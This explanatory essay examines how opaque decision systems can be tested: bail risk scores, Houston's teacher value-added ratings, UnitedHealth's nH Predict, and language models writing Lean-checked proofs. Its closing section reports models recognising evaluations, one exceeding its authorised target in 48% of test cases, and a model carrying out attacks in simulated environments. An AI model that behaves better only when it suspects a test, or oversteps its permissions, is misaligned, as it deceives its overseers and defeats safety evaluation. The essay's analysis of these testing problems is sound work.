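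Researchers can sometimes do without the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) describe conditions under which they can construct a program that is more accurate for two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. They measure fairness by comparing the share of each group that receives each decision, which requires no outcomes. They have not yet applied the method to real cases.

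*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) returns to the New York judges and considers what would happen if the strictest 90% released defendants at the same rate as the most lenient 10%, or if the city released everyone. The first policy is easier to assess because some judges already release defendants at that rate, while no judge's record shows what would happen if everyone were released.

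Even randomised trials leave some outcomes unobserved. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a trial in Utah that randomly assigned recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, to some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that researchers in an earlier trial of the same score could not observe how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved without that requirement. That earlier trial also had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone. It could show whether the score changed judges' decisions, and Steging and Zbiegień cite a large trial in which the score had little effect on detention.

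The most direct solution would be to release a few high-scoring defendants at random and see what they did. Few courts would agree to this, although something similar already happens by accident because some judges are more lenient than others.

For rare violent crimes, the scores may be too weak to justify detention even if the missing outcomes differ considerably from the observed ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) assumes that 3% of released defendants will be arrested for violence. For a flagged defendant to have an even chance of such an arrest, the flag must be about 32 times as common among people who will be violent as among those who won't. Existing tools have ratios of only between 2 and 6. At a ratio of 6, about 16% of flagged defendants would be violent, so a court would detain about six people to prevent one violent offence. If the true rate of violence were 6%, the ratio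 would still need to be about 16.

### Arrests and missed hearings are not crimes

Even if every outcome were available, the records would show arrests instead of crimes. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but they arrest only a third of those in the other. The recorded arrest rates will be 15% and 10%. A score that rates people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as riskier will fit the records well, even though people in both places offend at the same rate. External validation will not expose the error if police elsewhere patrol in the same way.

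ProPublica quotes a Canadian research team that suspected that bias in the justice system might distort measurements of true reoffending. If so, some of the difference between black and white arrest rates in Broward County may reflect how police operate there, though the arrest records alone cannot show how much.

A missed court date is easier to record accurately, but it is a different outcome from a new arrest. When Kleinberg and colleagues write about reducing "crime" in New York, their main figures refer to missed court dates. They estimate that the same ranking would also reduce new arrests by 11%, which is more relevant to public safety but brings back the problem with arrests. A defendant who misses a court date may have fled or may have been unable to get time off work.

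### Rudin's case for readable rules

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age and previous offences, a model that people can understand can often predict as well as a black box. If it can, there is no reason to accept the black box for an important decision, even if it has passed its tests.

Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search the Broward data for a short set of rules. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. GCN (2018) reports that the rules were short enough to fit on a business card and predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS.

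These rules need testing as much as COMPAS does, and missing outcomes affect both. With the rules, however, a defendant can easily see whether a wrong entry for previous offences changed the result. A judge can also see that the rules ignore a new job, for example, and consider it separately.

Other evidence supports Rudin on this kind of data. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, found that logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. *Bias in AI systems* concludes that nobody has justified the continued use of complex proprietary models such as COMPAS. The case against COMPAS is especially strong because its opacity comes from secrecy. If it uses only six inputs, equivant could publish the formula without making it less accurate.

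The New York study is the best evidence on the other side. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their program's gains were 25% larger than those from logistic regression. The two methods often placed different defendants in the riskiest 1%. Of the released defendants whom only the program put in that group, 54% missed court, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression put there. This difference would matter to a court that detains few people, but an average over all defendants could hide it. Logistic regression is only one readable method, though. The improved additive model in the pneumonia project matched the neural networks, and a similar model might have done better than logistic regression in New York too.

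Medical imaging is the basis for a stronger objection to Rudin. A mammogram has millions of pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means little by itself, so developers have no items like age and previous offences to put in a short rule. Neural networks can learn useful patterns directly from the pixels. Rudin's claim is mainly about data with meaningful items, but her group has also designed more readable networks for images. One identifies a bird by matching parts of a photograph to parts of training photographs. A person can judge whether the matches make sense, but it is still hard to follow how the network measures similarity. Anyone who proposes a black box should therefore first compare it with the best readable alternative. A black box may perform better on mammograms, but COMPAS has not outperformed readable models for bail.

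### The critique of predictive optimization

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan doubt that a readable score would solve the main problems. Their paper *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) criticises the use of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and to make decisions about them based on those predictions. They examined eight such applications, including COMPAS, and argued that these tools fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Their objections include the gap between what developers measure and what they care about, training data that differ from the cases a tool is used on, and the limits on how well anyone can predict people's lives.

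They also argue that a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision. Suppose a defendant is likely to miss court because no bus runs to the courthouse. A score may correctly rate the risk as high, and the judge may detain the defendant. Arranging a lift could solve the problem with far less burden on everyone, but the score gives the judge no reason to think of it.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because they thought it avoided this difficulty. Jail reliably prevents defendants from missing court, so the judge needs to predict only what they would do if released. They accept that sentencing is different, since judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Their argument works when jail and release are the only choices. A court that can also offer transport or send reminders needs to know how much each would help, which a risk score does not measure.

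If courts abandoned scores, judges would still have to make their own predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict which defendants judges would release, then used its predictions to decide who should go free. The model did better than the judges it imitated, apparently because it left out their inconsistency from case to case. Wang and her colleagues have good reasons to demand more evidence before a court adopts a score, but a court without one has the same difficulty finding out how often its judges detain people unnecessarily.

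## Teacher ratings and insurance predictions that outsiders could not check

Journalists could test COMPAS without its formula because Florida's open-records law gave them the scores and the later arrests. Teachers in Houston could lose their jobs over their ratings, but those who wanted to check a rating had neither the formula nor most of the data. Some American patients and their families have made a related complaint about nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. Critics often cite the Houston ratings and nH Predict as opaque and impossible to check.

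### How Houston scored its teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved, an approach known as value-added modelling. It bought the scores from SAS, a software company, whose product is called EVAAS. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the method in outline. The software compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move the result:

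index = value-added score / standard error

A teacher with an index between −1 and 1 had "no detectable difference" from the average. An index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands, called "well below".

Suppose a teacher's pupils improve by 3 points less than average and the standard error is 2. The index is −1.5, so the teacher is rated "below". With twice as many pupils and the same shortfall, the standard error would fall to about 1.4, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of pupils. The index would then be −2.1, and the rating would be "well below". The rating therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the shortfall.

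Pupils' progress made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first, and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it reported that 20% to 25% of those teachers left each year. The district said it never dismissed anyone on the score alone. The court found evidence to the contrary, including letters that recommended dismissing four teachers for lack of progress "as reflected by value-added scores".

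### What the teachers could not check

SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores. It gave teachers a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them, and the share of each pupil's teaching credited to them. Teachers could not use this to recalculate their scores, which also depended on the results of pupils elsewhere in the state. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, and still could not reproduce the scores.

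Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that if it changed the information for one of them, it would have to pay for a new analysis of all teachers, which might alter everyone else's reports. The court also reasoned that if one wrong score could change the rest, a teacher could be sure of her own score only by checking the data behind all of them.

The court also distinguished between a correctly calculated score and a valid one. A score is correctly calculated if the software works as SAS intended and uses the right data. It is valid if it reliably measures how well someone teaches. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor measure of teaching. And if a clerk credited a teacher with another class's results, the score would be wrong even if the method were perfect. The teachers' strongest claim was only about whether the scores were calculated correctly.

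### What the court decided

The Houston Federation of Teachers union and several of its members sued the district in 2014. The district asked Judge Stephen Smith to decide the case in its favour without a trial. In May 2017 he did so on all the claims but one.

The surviving claim relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, under which a state may not take away someone's property, including a protected job, without a fair procedure. Smith followed a 1982 decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. Nobody had kept the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith agreed that the teachers also needed a way to test the evidence against them, but he did not think this entitled them to SAS's secrets. He wrote that if a public agency can't give its employees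 a fair procedure while using a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy without disclosing the secrets.

The teachers lost their challenge to the quality of the scores when Smith dismissed their claims that the system was irrational, too vague or a breach of equal protection. They had argued that the ratings were volatile, biased against some kinds of class and out of line with other measures of teaching. Education Week (2017) reports their concern that teachers of high-achieving pupils, or of pupils still learning English, risked lower scores. But under the constitutional test, a policy only has to be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and governments may use "blunt tools". Rothstein had also conceded that there was fairly good evidence that teachers' scores correlated with their effect on test results.

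The judge therefore never found that the scores were inaccurate, and he left the question of whether Houston had violated anyone's rights for a trial. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* nevertheless says that a circuit court found a violation. The two sides settled in October 2017, before any trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston teachers, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. The district had already stopped using SAS's scores in 2016.

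### An average result and one teacher's score

Researchers had meanwhile tested whether value-added scores measure anything real. The main worry was that schools do not assign pupils at random. If a head teacher gives the most difficult children to the best teacher, that teacher may appear weak. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger addressed this in a Los Angeles experiment reported in 2008. They calculated scores from earlier years for 78 pairs of teachers, then randomly assigned each pair's two classes between them. Scores that took account of pupils' earlier results correctly predicted, on average, how much better one class would do than the other.

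The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which Kane led, ran a larger experiment of this kind in several American cities. In 2013 it reported that a rating combining value-added scores, classroom observations and pupil surveys also predicted results well on average. Kane testified for the district in the Houston case, according to Ravitch's *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (2017). The two experiments are good evidence that scores like Houston's contain useful information about teachers as a group, though neither tested Houston's own scores.

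Results from random assignment are much weaker evidence about any one teacher than about a group. Suppose 100 teachers all have scores six points below average, and after random assignment their classes do six points worse than average. Every teacher might be six points below average, or 50 might be 12 points below and the other 50 average. The prediction for the group is right either way, but in the second case a district that dismissed all 100 would lose 50 average teachers.

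Chance alone would put some teachers in the lowest band. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a teacher whose effect is exactly average has a 2.3% chance of an index below −2. In a district with 4,000 such teachers, about 90 would be rated "well below" in a given year. More data helps slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many pupils, or about four years of classes of the same size. In a Tennessee case about bonuses, a federal judge thought it rational to rely on a 68% confidence level. A cut-off at that level, one standard error from the average, would place about 16% of exactly average teachers below average.

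A researcher with enough data could have measured how well Houston's scores worked overall, but a teacher facing dismissal could not find out whether her own score was right.

### What nH Predict does

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people, and private companies run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, many patients need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where staff provide daily nursing or physiotherapy. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has used a firm called naviHealth to manage such care since July 2019, and bought it in 2020. naviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how many days of care each new patient should need by comparing them with a pool of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered,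 a newsletter critical of insurers.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how staff use nH Predict. A care coordinator, often a nurse or physiotherapist, uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to choose when to review whether the patient still needs to stay. Coordinators can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator is unsure, a doctor reviews the case under Medicare's rules, and UnitedHealth maintains that these doctors do not rely on nH Predict.

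The families suing the company dispute its account. Their lead case is that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. They say UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he no longer needed it, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and knew that it was usually wrong. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* adds that managers allegedly disciplined or dismissed employees who did not follow the model. According to Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, that claim came from the medical news organisation STAT, whose reporters also found that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

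Government investigators have established less than the lawsuit alleges. A US Senate inquiry found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth adopted the company and its software together, so the increase does not show which of them caused it. In June 2026, the US health department's inspector general reported on 19 insurers' 2024 decisions about admission to skilled nursing facilities. The report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), found that naviHealth had refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

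That is strong evidence of a problem at naviHealth, but not necessarily with nH Predict. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the refusals that the inspector general examined. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. The company says it does not use nH Predict in either setting, which suggests that a contractor can refuse a great deal of care without the software.

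### Where the lawsuit stands

The families filed their case in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, both about whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, in which it promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also hand over documents about its internal AI Review Board and the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not order it to release the source code or the underlying data, because she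 considered them irrelevant to a contract dispute. She left open whether the program had decided anyone's coverage.

In September 2026 Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to revise its defence (*Minute Entry*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and argues that the case should not become a class action on behalf of other patients. No judge has ruled on that yet. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December to request class status and set a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, since Elkins later extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September.

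### What the "90% error rate" measures

The 90% error rate that posts about the case often attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reported the figure from the complaint in 2023, along with an estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal when the company refuses to pay.

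If both figures are right, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Nobody reviews the other 9,980, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but patients who are very ill or have no family to help them may not appeal even when the denial was wrong.

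The inspector general's figures narrow the range somewhat. Across the 19 insurers, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refused admissions and won 95% of those appeals. So for every 1,000 refusals, insurers reversed 171, upheld 9 and never reconsidered 820. If a reversal means the refusal was wrong, at least 17% of refusals were wrong and at most 99% were. The minimum would be lower if insurers reversed some refusals because doctors sent new information. Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group quoted by MedCity News, objects that the 2024 data is out of date because insurers have since dropped millions of approval requirements. The data may be out of date on the number of refusals, but that does not explain why insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

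An insurer or regulator could estimate the share of denials that were wrong without examining how the program works. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 400 denials without knowing who had appealed, and the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

Even that would measure decisions rather than predictions. To find nH Predict's error rate, someone would have to compare the number of days it forecast for each patient with the number the patient needed. But the program may have influenced the only available record of how many days patients needed.

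### How a prediction can make itself come true

Suppose the program predicts a stay of 15 days for each of five patients, who actually need 12, 15, 18, 22 and 28 days. If they all stay as long as they need, the forecasts are wrong by 5.2 days on average. Now suppose the insurer stops paying on day 15 and everyone still there goes home. The recorded stays are then 12, 15, 15, 15 and 15 days. The average error falls to 0.6 days, even though the forecasts are no better, because the insurer's cutoff shortened three stays to match them.

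A target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction would have this effect, and the more modest use that UnitedHealth describes might too. If coordinators use the forecast to help choose review dates, a patient with a 15-day forecast may have a review around day 15, while a similar patient with a longer forecast has one later. Some patients with shorter forecasts will then leave earlier simply because someone checked sooner whether they could.

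The error can also grow. If the company trains the next version on the shortened stays without correcting for this, that version will predict an average stay of 14.4 days for such patients. If that prediction becomes the new limit for five similar patients, their average recorded stay drops to 13.9 days, though they need 19 on average. Each version would look accurate on the records produced under the previous one.

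Houston's teachers similarly alleged that the district required supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with the value-added scores. The district denied having such a policy. Judge Smith found a genuine dispute over the evidence, but he dismissed the equal protection claim that relied on it, so the question was never settled. If the teachers were right, a supervisor's low rating did not independently confirm a low score.

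The record here is complete and looks reassuring, unlike in bail cases, where the court knows that it has no record of what a detained defendant would have done. One remedy is to hide the forecast from staff for a random group of patients and see how long they stay. Researchers would also need to count falls and returns to hospital after patients go home, because a long stay does not prove that the patient needed every day of it.

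### The argument against opaque and untestable systems

The objection to using such systems for important decisions can be set out in four steps:

1. A decision that seriously affects someone needs a justification.
2. A system's output can help to justify a decision only if the people acting on it have some insight into how the system reached it, or a record showing that it is usually right in such cases.
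3. For this system, they have neither.
4. Therefore its output can't help to justify the decision.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement has to be about them. Few people would deny the first, but the second leaves out some kinds of evidence. Aviation authorities rely largely on how engineers developed and checked a program, and astronomers give some weight to agreement between independent methods. A defender could add both to the list, but neither would have helped Houston, which did not check SAS's work and had only the company's word for it. Judge Smith noted that most states set standards for drug-testing laboratories but that value-added ratings had nothing comparable.

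The third premise depends on who is acting. Engineers at SAS presumably understood their formula, but the district that was dismissing teachers did not. Value-added scores in general had a record that might justify using them to decide whose lessons to observe, but not to dismiss a particular teacher who had no way to find a mistake in the score. The third premise remains unproved for nH Predict, since UnitedHealth may have validation studies that outsiders have not seen. If the company's doctors really ignore the forecast when they refuse care, the argument doesn't apply to those refusals.

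Under this conclusion, the output may still be right, and people may still use it as a reason to look more closely. A school could respond to a low value-added score by sending an experienced colleague into the classroom, and a nurse who sees a forecast of 15 days could remember to order a walking frame.

### Untested people, trial runs and urgent decisions

The human judgements that would replace these scores may be untested too. If Houston stopped using the scores, it would rely more on head teachers who watch a few lessons a year, and it may never have measured how often they misjudge someone. A doctor's guess at how long a patient will need care may be just as untested. Human judgement is therefore not a safe default, but this is a reason for the district to test its head teachers too, not a reason to prefer the score. Human judgements are also easier to challenge, because people give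 reasons that the other side can check, even if those are not always their real reasons. A teacher can ask for a second observer, and a patient's doctor can point out that the patient can't yet climb the stairs at home.

A new system can build a record before anyone acts on its output, so requiring proof first would not prevent it from ever proving itself. The Massachusetts hospitals that ran a sepsis alarm without showing its scores to staff got their record without exposing patients to its mistakes. UnitedHealth could do the same with nH Predict, and a school district could calculate teachers' scores for several years before attaching consequences to them. Supervised use, in which a person has the final say, is less informative than it sounds. If supervisors usually defer to the program or have a target for agreeing with it, years of use may show only that they agreed with it.

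The hardest cases are those in which nobody can wait. When a new disease spreads, doctors may have to choose between an untested forecast and no forecast at all. It can then be reasonable to act on weak evidence, so the second premise is too strict for emergencies. But the evidence is still weak, which favours the choice that is easier to reverse. An insurer unsure whether a patient is ready to leave can pay for a few more days and review the case again, whereas a patient sent home too early may fall and suffer permanent harm. Houston's decisions were not urgent, because contracts came up for renewal on a fixed timetable and the district could have watched a teacher it had doubts about for another year.

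### Whether a good record is enough

Some people think even a good record would not be enough to justify using these systems, because a person who loses a job or a benefit is owed reasons as well as accuracy. On this view, often called the Explainability Thesis, people should use a system for important decisions only if they can understand why it makes its predictions.

Jasmine Leonard, a former software developer writing for the RSA, a British charity, agrees that important decisions need explanations, since a prisoner who wants to appeal against a parole refusal has to know the board's reasons. But she separates the decision from the prediction behind it. A doctor can explain a prescription by saying that the drug has cured many similar patients and will probably cure this one. The prediction is part of the explanation, and the drug's record justifies it, so the patient does not need to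 know the chemistry.

She applies the same standard to software, which should predict at least as accurately as a trained person and any other readily available system. Someone who objects to a decision can then argue either that the prediction is irrelevant to it or that the system isn't accurate enough. She doubts that an explanation would add much. In her example, a lender refuses a mortgage because its software wrongly predicts, based on a lack of credit history, that the applicant will default. Knowing this would not let the applicant prove the prediction wrong, and nobody can go back and build up a credit history.

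Leonard's argument works well against the demand that everyone be able to follow a system's inner workings. It overlooks a third ground for objection: an accurate system may have received the wrong facts. If the applicant does have a credit history and the lender has confused two people with the same name, the applicant needs to know the reason for the refusal. The air traffic controllers were in this position. Drug tests had a good record, and the controllers did not dispute the chemistry. They wanted to find out whether the laboratory had mixed up or damaged their samples, and the court held that they were entitled to a way of testing that.

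So a record of accuracy is not always enough, but people may need far less than a full explanation. A teacher would need the data used to calculate her score and an independent body that could rerun the calculation. A patient would need to see the facts the insurer relied on, such as whether it believed someone was at home to help.

Reasons also help people see what to do differently. Leonard mentions this only in passing, but it was a large part of the ratings' purpose in schools. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012) note in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)* that the system's promoters saw helping teachers improve as its greatest benefit. However strong the evidence that the index is accurate, a teacher who scores −2.1 learns only that something is wrong, not what to change.

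### Calls for a ban and rights to an explanation

In October 2017, the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, recommended that public agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using black boxes. Its *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies* cited the Houston case as one reason. It described the algorithm as "exposed to be deeply flawed", but the judge had not found that.

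The recommendation's opening words would rule out any opaque system, however well tested. On that reading, a hospital would have to give up the diabetic-eye test despite its successful trial. But the institute also says it wants to end "unreviewed or unvalidated" use of models, and asks that such systems at least be open to public auditing, testing and review. It compares AI with new drugs, which companies must test before sale and monitor afterwards. This suggests a weaker reading, which would allow opaque systems that are open to these checks. The weaker reading is easier to defend, and it would still have ruled out Houston's scores. It would not clearly cover UnitedHealth, a private company that administers a public benefit.

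Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that the people who run such systems often choose to keep them opaque. A vendor can publish how many people its system approved and refused, and how its errors are distributed, without revealing any code. He is right that "it's proprietary" is no answer to a question about error rates. But the figures need careful selection, as his own example shows. He treats the lawsuit's reversal and appeal rates as proof that nH Predict produced errors on a large scale, but so few people appealed that the true error rate is almost unknown. Publishing the results of a random review would be more useful.

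Existing law gives people some rights to an explanation, and the strongest are in Europe. The EU's data protection law entitles someone subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to a clear account of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh that claim against the person's rights. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role of certain high-risk systems in a decision.

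The United States has no general right of this kind. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and public employees can rely on the Constitution, as Houston's teachers did. These protections often depend on how much the output influenced the decision. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Houston similarly argued that the value-added score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but Judge Smith found this implausible because the district aimed to remove low scorers. The EU's court has likewise treated a credit score as the decision itself when a lender relies on it heavily.

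For UnitedHealth's patients, much therefore depends on whether doctors really made the decisions. The families also argue that the company broke a promise in its contracts to explain its refusals in writing. Under Medicare's rules, a patient whose nursing care is about to end receives a standard notice and gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. If the lawsuit is right, only the roughly 0.2% of patients who appeal would see that explanation.

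## Language models: proofs that can be checked and advice that cannot

nH Predict and Houston's teacher ratings each did one job, so it made sense to ask whether the whole system was testable. A language model does many jobs. Developers train this kind of neural network on vast amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. The same model may write a mathematical proof, look for weaknesses in a computer network and advise on a research plan. People can check the proof completely, but they can test the work on the network only in part, and they may have no way to test the advice. The answer to whether a language model is testable therefore depends on what someone uses it for.

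### Proofs that a computer can check

On 23 November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a matrix, a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 matrix with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both calculations quickly become longer as the matrix grows, and for a 13 × 13 matrix each has more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

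A well-known shortcut computes the determinant of that matrix with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of steps needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Mathematicians write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP, and it is now proved.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, but nobody has to follow it to know that the argument is valid. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language for stating mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. A Lean proof starts from basic assumptions called axioms, and every step must apply one of a fixed set of rules to what came before. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule.

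For example, suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They define an even number as one that equals 2*m* for some whole number *m*. They must then show that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, there is a whole number *k* for which *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The prover proposes *k* = *m* + *n*, and the kernel confirms from the rules of arithmetic that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). The check is the same whether the proposal came from a mathematician, a neural network or a random guess.

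The prover's error rate therefore hardly matters. If a model fails to prove a hard theorem 999 times in 1,000 and its attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct proof, which Lean will identify. A hospital could not use a diagnostic program with that error rate, because it has no quick way to identify the correct diagnosis.

### What people still have to check

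Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what the prover meant. If someone mistakenly defined an even number as one that equals *m* for some whole number *m*, every whole number would be even. Lean would accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would be worthless.

Anthropic warns about this gap in its notes on VP ≠ VNP, according to NDTV. To rely on the result, a reader has to check how the Lean files define the permanent and count arithmetic steps, but can skip the long argument connecting them.

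When mathematicians already have a trusted formal statement of a theorem, a program can compare the proved statement with it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had converted the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic reported that a program had confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can "prove" a false statement by adding it as an axiom.

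Some problems ask the solver to supply part of the statement, which makes the comparison harder. Suppose the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true and prove the answer. A solver could enter the conjecture itself as the answer, then prove only that the conjecture is true exactly when it is true. Lean's documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in a definition.

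The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a later version fixes it. Checking a proof with separately written checkers gives some protection, because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each one. Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture passed three such checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

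Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof of Fermat's theorem, took another precaution with Claude's version. He asked an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since such a line might exploit a bug. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agent flagged about 100 lines, few enough for a person to read.

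Readers also have to compare a theorem with what its publisher claims about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was narrower than its announcement. Lean also does not check who deserves credit. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in them.

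These checks are much easier than following the proof, and a mathematician can do them without knowing how the model works.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

For most uses of a language model, no program can check the output the way Lean checks a proof. A company may want to know whether a model will stay within its permissions while working on a computer for hours. The company usually gives the model tasks in a simulated office or network and counts how often the model does something forbidden. The result applies to real work only if the simulated tasks are representative of that work.

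A language model may notice signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently because of them. "Evaluation awareness" is researchers' term for the ability to tell. Fingerprint examiners may also behave differently in a test, but researchers know when the examiners know they are being tested. Testers of a language model try to make the situation look real and can't be sure they have succeeded.

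*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) described an early and obvious case of a model recognising a test, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Such recognition has since made good test results harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

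Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw the model carry out attacks in simulated environments. The 41.1% figure and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score come from different tests, so they don't show that the model got that score by recognising the test. But a perfect score on one test did not mean that the model would behave well in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

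If a newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, its score alone would not show whether it really behaved better or had only become better at recognising simulations.

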